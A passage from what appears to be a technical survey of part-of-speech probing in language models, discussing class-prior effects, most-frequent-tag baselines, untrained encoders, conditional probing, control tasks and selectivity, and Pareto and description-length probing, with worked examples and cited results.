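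Regularisation matters because a flexible probe can fit the shuffled training labels and apply those random patterns to new tokens. If it labelled a random 80% of the held-out tokens NOUN, its accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A shuffled-label score below the 80% majority baseline is therefore a sign of overfitting, and comparing the real score with it would exaggerate what the vectors contribute.

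Shuffling labels within groups can test for a more specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. The real probes' ROC areas exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For parts of speech, a researcher could shuffle tags only among tokens of the same word type. This would preserve how often each word carries each tag and break only the link between the tag and the context.

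### What recent studies report

Accuracy is still a common metric. *Every Part Has Its Role* (Iyer and Shani, 2026) trains linear probes for nouns, verbs and adjectives on versions of Llama-3-8B and reports the average change in accuracy at each layer. Comparing models on the same tokens keeps the class prior constant, but the prior still affects the size of the differences in accuracy. In the noun-verb example, moving the means from one to two standard deviations apart raises accuracy by 15 points with equal counts but by only 7 with 80% nouns.

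Several studies combine accuracy with selectivity, the difference between accuracy on the real task and on a control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) does this for small nonlinear part-of-speech probes in six languages. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) does it for linear probes on two Pythia models, using 16 tags from the English Web Treebank. Both draw the random control labels from the real tag distribution. The real and control tasks should therefore have similar majority baselines, and a probe that learned only the class prior would have a selectivity near zero.

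The Pythia study excludes punctuation, which raises the share of nouns to about 19%, and keeps only tags with at least 100 training tokens and 10 test tokens. These minimums are useful but low, because with 10 test tokens each error changes a tag's recall by 10 points.

*Holmes* scores classification tasks by macro F1 and defines selectivity as a difference between F1 scores. Its probes use the last layer of 59 language models. The average macro F1 is around 0.3 on data sets with many labels, including part-of-speech tagging. This is far below the 97.2% accuracy that Hewitt and Liang reported for ELMo, but the two figures differ in model, layer and data as well as metric. Recall for each tag would show how much of the gap comes from rare tags. The main text of *Holmes* instead reports part-of-speech accuracy for each of the 20 most common tokens. On these, Waldis and colleagues found higher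 and more consistent accuracy for BERT and RoBERTa than for GPT-2, a model of similar size that reads only from left to right.

Reporting accuracy alone can hide an improvement that macro F1 reveals. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) predicts tags from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Across three layers, from early to late, macro F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.79 and then 0.81, while accuracy stayed at 0.87 or 0.88.

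Accuracy and macro F1 can also differ outside probing. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) prompted models to tag English letters from the Late Modern period. The best accuracy was about 97%, but macro F1 was about 87%, mainly because of rare tags. Replacing the prompt's detailed guidelines with training examples improved macro F1 by about 10% but barely changed accuracy.

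Some probe studies also adjust training for uneven classes. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), which identifies the news sources a question refers to, uses class weights and ensures that rare sources occur in every test fold. It reports macro F1 alongside micro F1, which pools all decisions and so depends mostly on common sources. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses class weights and ROC area for probes that detect false answers, but cautions that uneven classes still affect how its Hindi and mixed Hindi-English results should be interpreted. An uneven data set may contain very few examples of the smaller class, which neither class weights nor a different score can make up for.

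Results for individual tags are the most informative and take little space. *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026) publishes precision, recall and F1 for each of 15 tags in Marathi, though for a fully trained tagger rather than a probe. F1 is above 91% for nouns, verbs and punctuation and around 75% for adjectives, adverbs and particles. Proper nouns and interjections lower the average most. Aduah and Meyer give one part-of-speech score for each model, layer and language, so readers can't tell which tags a layer represents well.

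### A reporting recipe

For a part-of-speech probe, the following would let readers judge the effect of the class prior:

1. The number of tokens and word types for each tag, in both the training and the held-out data, with the majority baseline.
2. Recall for each tag. Accuracy is the average of these values weighted by the tag shares, so readers can recalculate it for a different mixture of tags.
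3. Balanced accuracy before and after subtracting the log prior.
4. ROC area for a two-tag probe, or the unadjusted probe's held-out cross-entropy beside the tag entropy for a full tagset.
5. The same results with a stated limit on tokens per word type.
6. The shuffled-label score, with the same regularisation as the real probe.

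## How far recognising the word alone goes

A probe that stored only the usual tag of each word would label most of a text correctly. The word-specific tag prior, p(t | w), sets the limit for such a probe. Someone who sees the word type but not the sentence can do no better than give the word's most common tag, so the highest accuracy they can reach is

Σ p(w) × max p(t | w)

Here p(w) is the share of tokens of word type w, the maximum is over tags, and the sum is over all word types. Suppose a text consisted of 9,872 tokens of "the" and 228 of "work", with each word's tags in the same proportions as in Universal Dependencies. Always answering "determiner" for "the" would be right 9,860 times, and always answering "noun" for "work" would be right 121 times. Overall accuracy would be 98.8%, even though the answer for "work" would be right only 53% of the time, because "work" makes up only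 2% of the tokens.

### The most-frequent-tag baseline

Researchers use the probe's own training data to estimate the highest accuracy possible from recognising the word alone. They build a lookup table of each word type's most frequent tag and assign that tag to every held-out token of the word. Words missing from the training data get a default tag. The table's accuracy on the held-out tokens is the most-frequent-tag baseline. The table is wrong when a token's tag differs from its word's most frequent tag in the training data, or when the word is new and the default tag is incorrect.

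*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that a lookup table from words to tags scores 89.9% on the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags. Always guessing the most common tag overall would do far worse. Hewitt and Liang's 97.2% for ELMo comes from the same treebank, so a lookup table could account for all but about 7 points of it.

The baseline only shows how much of the probe's score memorisation could explain. It doesn't show that the probe works like a lookup table, because a probe that had found a property shared by all nouns would also label "garden" correctly.

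### Why the baseline is high

Most words, like "the", have one tag nearly all the time, and few are common as both nouns and verbs. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, combined six English treebanks with 706,323 tokens and found 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb. The count leaves out rarer words and other kinds of ambiguity, such as "that" as a pronoun or a conjunction, but it suggests that few tokens in ordinary text can test whether a probe distinguishes nouns from verbs by context.

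A lookup table also needs little training data to cover most of a text, because a few word types supply many of the tokens. "The" alone makes up 4% of the English Web Treebank. Under Zipf's law, a rough rule for word counts, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. With a vocabulary of 50,000 types, the 100 most common would supply about 46% of all tokens, and the 1,000 most common about 66%.

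Zhang and Bowman's baselines for smaller training sets are consistent with this. The baseline still scores 88.6% with 10% of the training sentences. With 1%, or about 400 sentences, it scores 81.8%, only 8 points below the baseline trained on the full set.

The choice of tags matters too. The Penn tagset's finer verb tags make "walked" ambiguous between past tense and past participle. Zhang and Bowman also tested supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that specify which kinds of phrase a word can combine with. For example, a verb with an object and a verb without one have different supertags. The most-frequent-tag baseline for supertags is 71.6%, so recognising the word helps much less when the label depends heavily on the rest of the sentence.

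### Untrained encoders

Unlike a lookup table, a contextual representation includes information about the neighbouring words, which a probe may be able to exploit even if the model has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman tested this with untrained models.

Their models were LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector after each word. They trained some on language modelling and others on translation, on predicting neighbouring sentences or on reproducing the input (autoencoding), using between 1 million and 63 million sentences. For comparison, they also used untrained LSTMs with random weights. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which is more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on all of the Penn Treebank's training sentences, on 10% of them or on 1%.

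The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for one of the two untrained models and the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. "Word vectors" are the static vectors that enter the LSTM.

| | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-tag baseline | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Untrained model, word vectors | 90.2% | 88.3% | 79.1% |
| Untrained model, best LSTM layer | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
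| Language model, word vectors | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Language model, best LSTM layer | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained model is about 3 points behind the language model and nearly 4 above the most-frequent-tag baseline, so random weights account for more than half of the language model's advantage over that baseline. Autoencoders did slightly worse than the untrained model, reaching at most 93.1%. Comparing a trained model only with the baseline would therefore overstate the effect of training.

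The untrained model's random word vectors work much like a lookup table. The vector for "garden" is no more similar to the one for "house" than to the one for "provide", so the probe has to learn each word separately, and with enough data its accuracy stays close to the baseline.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe memorises combinations of words. An untrained LSTM mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours in a random but fixed way. The vector for "walk" therefore differs after "the" and after "they", and with 40,000 training sentences the probe can learn which mixtures go with which tag. 400 sentences contain too few examples for this. The mixing then makes the word itself harder to recognise, which would explain why accuracy drops to 74.5%, below both the baseline and the model's own word vectors.

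To check this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a single hidden state. The untrained LSTMs did better than every trained one. If tagging depended only on access to neighbouring words, the untrained models should also have done better at tagging, but they did worse. They conclude that training produces representations of grammar beyond word identity.

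This is good evidence, but the test left out the most common words, such as "the" and "to", which are the neighbours that help most in telling nouns from verbs. It used about 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the treebank. A trained model could discard the identity of mid-frequency neighbours but keep that of "the", and a probe could still use that information.

The results with 1% of the data are stronger evidence in the language model's favour. Its static word vectors score 89.7%, 8 points above the baseline and more than 10 above random vectors. Static vectors contain nothing about the sentence, so this difference can't come from context and must come mostly from similarities between words. The probe learns what the vectors of a few hundred nouns have in common and applies it to nouns that it has rarely or never seen. With all the data, the advantage shrinks to less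 than a point because the probe has seen nearly every word that matters, so a large training set can hide the structure that a probe is supposed to detect.

The architecture alone can make part of speech easier to read from one layer than from another. Earlier work on translation models found it easier to read from the first LSTM layer than from the second, and the untrained model shows the same order, 93.7% against 90.5%. The order therefore doesn't show by itself that a trained model learned to put grammar in the first layer.

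A linear probe may benefit less from random weights, because it can't store a separate label for each combination of words. However, it can add a score for the word to a score for its neighbour, and "her" or "they" before "love" would often be enough to determine its tag. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a sensible baseline for linear probes too.

### How much uncertainty the word removes

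Pimentel and colleagues measured in bits how much the word alone contributes. They trained probes on three kinds of input and recorded how much of the 3.61 bits of tag entropy in their English data each one left unresolved:

- A one-hot code, which identifies the word type and says nothing else about it. 0.64 bits of uncertainty remained, so the word's identity removed 82%.
- A fastText vector, a static vector that fastText builds from the word and its spelling. 0.39 bits remained, so the vector removed 89%.
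- The word's vector from multilingual BERT. 0.23 bits remained, so the vector removed 94%.

By this measure, the word alone supplies most of what BERT does. They define BERT's gain as the uncertainty left by the static vector minus the uncertainty left by the contextual one:

gain = H(T | static vector) − H(T | contextual vector)

In English, the gain is 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 bits over the one-hot code. The table shows the share of tag uncertainty that each input removed in six of the eleven languages, computed from the entropies.

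| Language | Training tokens | One-hot code | fastText | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Korean | 295,899 | 62% | 80% | 89% |
| English | 203,762 | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 75% | 94% | 92% |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 71% | 92% | 88% |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 53% | 72% | 76% |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. BERT's measured gain over fastText was negative in the other six, although close to zero in Telugu.

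A true gain can't be negative. BERT's vector for a token depends on the word, so a perfect probe could work out the word from it and then do whatever the fastText probe does. Real probes are imperfect, and a probe's measured loss is the true uncertainty plus some excess caused by its own errors. So

measured gain = true gain + excess of the fastText probe − excess of the BERT probe

The gain is negative when BERT's information is harder to extract from limited data than fastText's. A negative gain for Turkish therefore means that this probe, with 37,769 training tokens, extracted more information about tags from fastText's static vectors than from BERT. It is not evidence against context as a source of information about Turkish tags.

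The fastText figures overstate what a probe can achieve from the word-specific tag prior alone. Because fastText uses spelling, its vectors for two Finnish nouns with the same case ending are related even if one of them never occurs in the treebank. It is also trained on a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Both can give a probe grammatical information about new words. In Finnish, fastText removes 94% of the uncertainty and the one-hot code removes 75%, a much larger difference than in English, where endings carry less grammatical information.

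The one-hot code is closer to a pure lookup table, but it probably understates the prior because it carries no information about words outside the training data. Marathi has many such words because its treebank is very small, so part of the difference between Marathi's 53% and Czech's 89% must come from treebank size.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech is not very ambiguous, and that tagging is therefore not a very informative task for probing. By contrast, dependency labels rely more on the sentence, because they give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. On these labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, with a gain in English of 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total uncertainty.

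BERT's gain for tags looks small or large depending on the denominator, though. The 0.16 bits in English are 4% of the original 3.61, but 41% of the 0.39 that fastText leaves unresolved. BERT also removes 64% of the uncertainty that the one-hot code leaves. In Zhang and Bowman's results, the lookup table is wrong on 10.1% of tokens and the language model's probe on 3.1%, a reduction of more than two thirds. The uncertainty that remains once the word is known is the right denominator for measuring how well a model represents the context-dependent part of grammar, while the full entropy is the right one for judging how much a raw probe score reveals.

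### Information beyond the baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's assumes that the representation contains all the information in the baseline, in an equally accessible form, and adds to it. This assumption can be wrong, because a representation might lose the word's identity while keeping information from the context about its tag.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tokens, half are nouns and half are verbs. The word type determines the tag for 900 of them. The other 100 are tokens of words like "love", which are nouns half the time. A lookup table gets the 900 right and half of the 100, for 95% accuracy. Suppose a representation consists of a single number, which is 1 if an ambiguous token is a noun, −1 if it is a verb and 0 for every unambiguous token. A probe on this representation gets all 100 ambiguous tokens right but performs at chance on the other 900, for 55% accuracy.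 Subtracting the lookup table's accuracy from the probe's gives −40 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the lookup table lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the baseline to both probes. Let b be the baseline vector, such as the word's static vector, and h the representation under study. Subtraction computes

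score(h) − score(b)

Conditional probing computes

score(b and h together) − score(b and zeros)

The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. In the invented example, a probe given both the word and the number reaches 100%, and the conditional score is 5 points. Whether the representation repeats what the word already shows does not affect this score.

When the score is the negative of the loss in bits, conditional probing estimates how much usable information h adds to b, meaning information that a chosen type of classifier, here a linear one, can use. Ordinary information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. For a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a linear classifier can use only the original. With perfect probes, subtraction and conditioning would agree whenever h determines the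 word, so Pimentel and colleagues could treat their gain as conditional information, though Hewitt and colleagues point out that they still measured it by subtraction. With linear probes the results can differ, because a hidden state may determine the word but contain it in a form that weighted sums can't recover well.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to predict 17 coarse part-of-speech tags on OntoNotes, a large annotated English corpus, with the static input layer as the baseline. In RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, a probe on that layer alone reached 90.8% accuracy. The table shows the gains for later layers under the two methods, in bits per token, calculated as differences between their reported losses.

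| RoBERTa layer | Loss, layer alone | Gain by subtraction | Loss, with input layer | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.219 | 0.109 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.207 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.116 | 0.219 |

Measured by subtraction, part of speech is most accessible at layer 4, and its accessibility falls by a fifth by layer 12. This agrees with the usual account, in which lower layers handle grammar and higher layers handle meaning. The conditional gain, however, hardly declines, staying between 0.224 and 0.227 bits from layer 3 to layer 11 and reaching 0.219 at the last layer.

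So the later layers mostly lose information about which word the token is, or make it harder to read, but keep what the context contributes to the tag. The drop in raw accuracy looks small, from 97.6% at layer 4 to 96.9% at layer 12. Adding the input layer to layer 12 brings accuracy back up to 97.5%.

ELMo gave a similar result. Its first contextual layer gains 0.20 bits and its second 0.16 when measured by subtraction, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 when measured by conditional probing. Hewitt and Liang suspected in 2019 that much of the difference between these layers came from how easily a probe could identify the word, and the conditional results largely support this. Conditioning on the input layer narrowed the differences between RoBERTa's layers for dependency labels but left the pattern unchanged for named entities and sentiment.

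The method removes only what a linear probe can read from the static vector. RoBERTa's static vectors have far fewer dimensions than English has words, so a linear probe can't store an arbitrary tag for each word. If a later layer rearranged the same word-level information into a form that a linear probe could read more easily, the conditional gain would include it even though the information wasn't new. A one-hot baseline would avoid this for words in the training data, but it would require a much larger probe.

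### Baselines for newer models

Static input embeddings remain a strong baseline for larger models. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* compares probes on two layers of Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model from 2024, using the GUM treebank and 17 tags. Probes on the input embeddings reached 88% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.78, while probes on layer 30, near the end of the model, reached 92% and 0.84. Sparse autoencoder features from layer 30 only matched the embeddings, at 88% and 0.78. Their score alone therefore does not show that they encode contextual grammar, because the input embeddings do equally well without any information from the surrounding words.

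The 4-point difference between the embeddings and layer 30 is a poor estimate of what context adds, however, because a layer so close to the output may have lost word information, as RoBERTa's last layers did. The study also represents each word by its first subword. When a tokenizer splits a word, the embedding identifies only the first piece, and in a left-to-right model, layer 30 has no access to the later pieces at that position either. Both scores are therefore below what a whole-word representation might reach. A conditional probe with the word type as its baseline would measure how much of the remaining 12% error context can remove.

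Houghton and colleagues measured the influence of the word on the vectors directly, without asking what a probe could predict. They used six Pythia and BabyLM models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each of the 78 words that occur often enough as both noun and verb, they averaged its vectors in each use and split the average into parts:

M(w, c) = μ + α(w) + β(c) + γ(w, c)

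Here μ is the overall mean, α(w) is what "walk" has in common across its noun and verb uses, β(c) is what all the verbs or all the nouns share, and γ(w, c) is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. The word accounted for 66 to 85% of the variation among these averages, depending on the model. The shared difference between nouns and verbs accounted for 4 to 8%, and the part specific to a word in one use accounted for 10 to 24%.

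These are words for which a lookup table is least useful, and the identity of the word still dominates their vectors. That makes memorisation easy for a probe. It doesn't make the noun-verb difference hard to decode, because a small difference can separate two tags very accurately if it is consistent. (The shares also leave out variation from one sentence to the next, which makes up more than half of the total variation between tokens.)

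Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, approach the confound from the opposite direction by predicting the hidden state from known features of the word and sentence, a method they call an encoding probe. For BERT, the features include a fastText vector for the word and a set of grammatical features, such as its part of speech, dependency label and depth in the sentence's structure. They fit a linear regression with all the features, then leave out one set at a time and measure how much less of the variation in the hidden states the regression explains. If part of speech were only a by-product of word identity, leaving out the grammatical features should make no difference as long as the word vector stays in.

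Shen and colleagues report that grammatical and lexical features each contribute independently, which counts against the view that hidden states contain only word identity. The result is weaker evidence about tags in particular, because the grammatical features also include sentence position and tree depth, and any of these could explain the effect. The regression also shares a weakness with conditional probing, because a fastText vector represents the word imperfectly. If a tag helps predict a property of the word that the vector misses, the regression counts that property as grammar.

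## Control tasks and selectivity

A lookup table shows how much memorisation could contribute to a probe's score, but a particular probe may be unable to memorise that much from its input vectors. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. The task uses the same words and vectors as the real one, but its labels are random, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

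### How a control task works

For part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw one tag at random for each word type. The probability of drawing a tag equals its share of the tokens in the real data.
2. Give that tag to every token of the word type, in both the training and the held-out sentences.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings, to predict these labels from the same vectors.
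4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out tokens.

Selectivity is then

accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the control labels

If "garden" is randomly assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence, and knowing the tag for "house" doesn't help predict it. "Love" has the same tag as a noun in "Her love of music grew" and as a verb in "They love the garden". The probe therefore has to recognise each word and store its tag separately. If it does well on the real tags and badly on the random ones, it must be relying on something other than stored tags for individual words.

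### Results for ELMo

The table shows results for ELMo's first contextual layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Dropout, a popular way to restrict a probe, sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero at each training step. The rank-10 linear probe reduces each vector to ten weighted sums, then computes all 45 tag scores from them.

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
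|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real tags differs by half a point across the six probes, while selectivity ranges from 4 to 33 points. The large MLP memorises nearly all the control labels, with or without dropout. Limiting either kind of probe to ten dimensions barely lowers accuracy on the real tags but makes memorising harder. Hewitt and Liang also raised the MLP's selectivity by training it on fewer sentences, which fits the idea that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words.

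The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy is still high for random labels. By the earlier estimates, a linear probe on vectors of 1,000 numbers could store labels for about 1,000 word types, and the 1,000 most common words make up roughly two thirds of a text. A probe that stored those labels and guessed a tag with a 13% share for every other word would score about 70%. The match is partly luck, because ELMo's vectors for a word vary between sentences and the probe needn't store the most common words first.

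The same experiment compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained encoder that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. ELMo computes these vectors from spelling.

| Representation | Linear: real tags | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real tags | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
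| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probe accuracy is slightly lower on the second layer than on the first, and barely distinguishable from accuracy with random weights. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that does almost as well there must be using other information.

Conditional probing later supported this, but selectivity is weak evidence here of how well each representation encodes tags. Selectivity differs by 10.8 points between the untrained encoder and the second layer, and 10.5 of those points come from the control task, so the ranking mostly reflects how hard it is to recognise a word from each representation.

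A representation can therefore become more selective just by losing information, or less selective by gaining it. If a researcher appended a code for the word type to every ELMo vector, the tags would be at least as easy to predict as before, but accuracy on the control task would rise towards its maximum. Selectivity would then fall sharply.

### What the control holds fixed

The control task uses the same vectors, amount of training data and word frequencies as the real task. It matches the class prior only on average.

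Let f(w) be the share of tokens that belong to word type w, and let X(w) be 1 if w draws tag t and 0 otherwise. The share of tokens that carry t in the control task is

Σ f(w) × X(w)

Each X(w) has mean p(t) and variance p(t)(1 − p(t)). The draws are independent, so the share has mean p(t) and variance

p(t)(1 − p(t)) × Σ f(w)²

If a text had N equally common words, the sum of squares would be 1/N, and with thousands of words the share would hardly vary. In real text, a few common words dominate the sum. For example, if a tag has an expected share of 13% and the sum is 0.009, the same as for 111 equally common words, the variance is 0.13 × 0.87 × 0.009, or 0.00102. The standard deviation is then 3.2 percentage points, so the tag's share in the control task could easily be 10% or 16%. A single word can shift the share noticeably. If "the" makes up 4% of the tokens and gets this tag, the expected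 share rises to 16.5%.

With 45 tags, this variation makes little difference, because the class prior helps only with tokens that the probe fails to recognise. It matters more for a noun-verb probe on a short list of words. With twenty equally common words and an 80-to-20 split, the standard deviation is 8.9 points, so one draw might produce a majority baseline of 71% and another 89%. Repeating the draw several times and reporting the average and the spread is an easy solution.

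Selectivity corrects for a probe memorising each word's label, but not for its use of word frequency. In ordinary English, a common word is more likely than a rare one to be a determiner, but the control task removes this relationship by giving each word a random label. Information about frequency in the vectors therefore helps a probe predict the real tags but hardly helps it predict the random ones, which raises selectivity. The same is true of information about spelling, such as the ending "-ing", and about neighbouring words, such as "they" before a verb.

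### Selectivity without context

Static vectors can be highly selective if they already group words by their usual tag. Suppose half the tokens in a data set are nouns and half are verbs, and each word type is represented by the same number in every sentence, 1 if the word is usually a noun and −1 if it is usually a verb. If 5% of tokens carry their word's less common tag, a probe labels 95% correctly. On the control task, the probe can't distinguish "garden" from "house", so it does little better than chance, at about 50% if the random labels come out evenly. Selectivity is 45 points, close to the maximum of 50, even though the representation doesn't depend on the sentence.

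The untrained encoder shows a milder version of this with real data. Nobody trained it to use context, but a linear probe on it has a selectivity of 20.6 points. Much of that probably comes from its trained input vectors, since words with similar spelling or use get similar vectors. Some of the rest may come from neighbouring words.

High selectivity is evidence that the representations of words with the same tag share something. It doesn't show that the representation of "love" changes from noun-like to verb-like when the sentence changes. Researchers can test this by giving the probe the word's static vector as a baseline, as in conditional probing, or by scoring the probe on ambiguous words.

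### The case against control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to this one. They point out that the control task removes ambiguity. "Love" is either a noun or a verb in it, never both, and the task ends up looking unlike natural language. The best possible solution is then a lookup table that gives new words the most common label. Its accuracy is

1 − OOV rate × (1 − majority share)

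where the OOV (out-of-vocabulary) rate is the share of held-out tokens whose word type never occurs in the training data. With an OOV rate of 3% and a majority share of 13%, both illustrative, the table would score 97.4%.

Under this formula, a probe that only memorises words can have negative selectivity, so zero is the wrong reference point. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table scored 89.9% on the real Penn tags, where ambiguous words lower its accuracy by several points. If it scored about 97% on the control labels, its selectivity would be about −7. The large MLP's selectivity of 4.5 is well above that. This low selectivity shows that the MLP can memorise, but its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is far higher than memorising words alone would give.

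Selectivity can also be negative for a useful probe. Hewitt and Liang trained an MLP to find the word that each word depends on grammatically (a subject depends on its verb, for example). In the control version, each word type was randomly assigned to attach always to itself, always to the first word of the sentence or always to the last. The probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. Selectivity depends on how hard both tasks are, and the difficulty of random labels relative to the real task varies with the kind of grammar being probed.

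Another objection comes from Pimentel and colleagues, who ask why a probe should be penalised for memorisation when people learn a language partly by memorising words. A researcher who picks probes for high selectivity, they argue, picks those that are bad at memorising. The best answer is that the control task penalises memorisation by the probe, not by the language model. If the model has memorised that "garden" is a noun and encodes this in the word's vector, a probe can read it without storing anything about "garden". The control task exposes a probe that instead recognises "garden" and attaches a label it learned from the annotated data.

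The deepest disagreement is about the purpose of probing. Pimentel and colleagues define it as estimating how much information the representation R carries about the tag T. This mutual information, I(T; R), has a lower bound that any probe can supply:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − the probe's average loss

Here H(T) is the tag entropy, and the loss is the expected loss on new data. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a closer estimate, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the tags or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

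The two camps read the same errors differently. The large MLP often labels "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one, and the linear probe makes this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combines separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a distinction that the representation doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probe is more accurate overall, so a simpler one is more likely to mislead. With the two probes only 0.1 points apart on tags, the example can't settle much. (The MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives before another noun, as in "rental equipment".)

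If every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors together contain everything that the sentence contains. The information argument therefore implies that BERT carries exactly as much information about tags as the plain text does, and that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this odd consequence. Representations can still differ in how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the work on control tasks can also be read in terms of ease of extraction, and they urge researchers to define it more precisely.

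Control tasks are a defensible rough measure of whether a probe can learn the real tags more easily than arbitrary labels on the same words. If it can, that supports the modest conclusion that the vectors group words in a way that matches parts of speech better than it matches a random grouping.

### Accuracy, complexity and description length

Another approach is to measure the probe's complexity directly and report it beside its accuracy. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These form a curve, the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. The area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the curve in one number.

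For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, which reflects the overall size of the weights. For MLPs, they measure it by shuffling the tags over all tokens and recording how well the probe fits the shuffled tags in its training data.

On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText's static vectors and one-hot codes for word types both beat multilingual BERT at every nuclear norm. In English, one-hot codes did best with simple probes, and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, did best with complex ones. *Pareto Probing* concludes that tagging is too easy a task. A dictionary lookup was 86% accurate in English and 72% accurate in Marathi.

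However, part of the result may come from how complexity was measured. The penalty applied only to the probe's weight table, while the vectors for the one-hot codes were trained along with the probe. Training could therefore store tags in those vectors without adding to the measured complexity. The nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the vectors, because if every number in them doubles, weights half as large produce the same scores.

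Context made a clear difference on full dependency parsing, where the probe must predict the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. The hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly lower than fastText in Marathi, which has a very small treebank.

Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, combines accuracy and complexity in a single quantity. It asks how many bits someone would need to send all the tags to a receiver who already has the vectors. One version adds the cost of the labels to the cost of describing the probe's weights W:

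−log₂ p(labels | vectors, W) − log₂ p(W)

A probe with elaborate weights then does better only if it reduces the bits needed to encode the labels by more than the extra bits needed to encode its weights. The weakness, as *Pareto Probing* points out, is that the researcher chooses p(W), and a convenient choice can favour one probe over another.

Online coding avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. Before each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far. The block's code length is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels, so a task that the probe learns slowly needs a longer code. Since the method uses only the probe's probabilities, it can compare probes of different kinds.

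Researchers often turn the total codelength into a compression ratio. If they compare it with a uniform code, as *Holmes* does, uneven tag frequencies raise the ratio even when the representation contributes nothing. The increase is small for the 16 English tags. A uniform code uses 4 bits per token and the tag entropy is 3.61 bits, so a probe that has learned only the tag frequencies approaches a ratio of 4/3.61, or 1.11. Dividing the tag entropy by the probe's bits per token removes this increase, because the same probe then approaches a ratio of 1.

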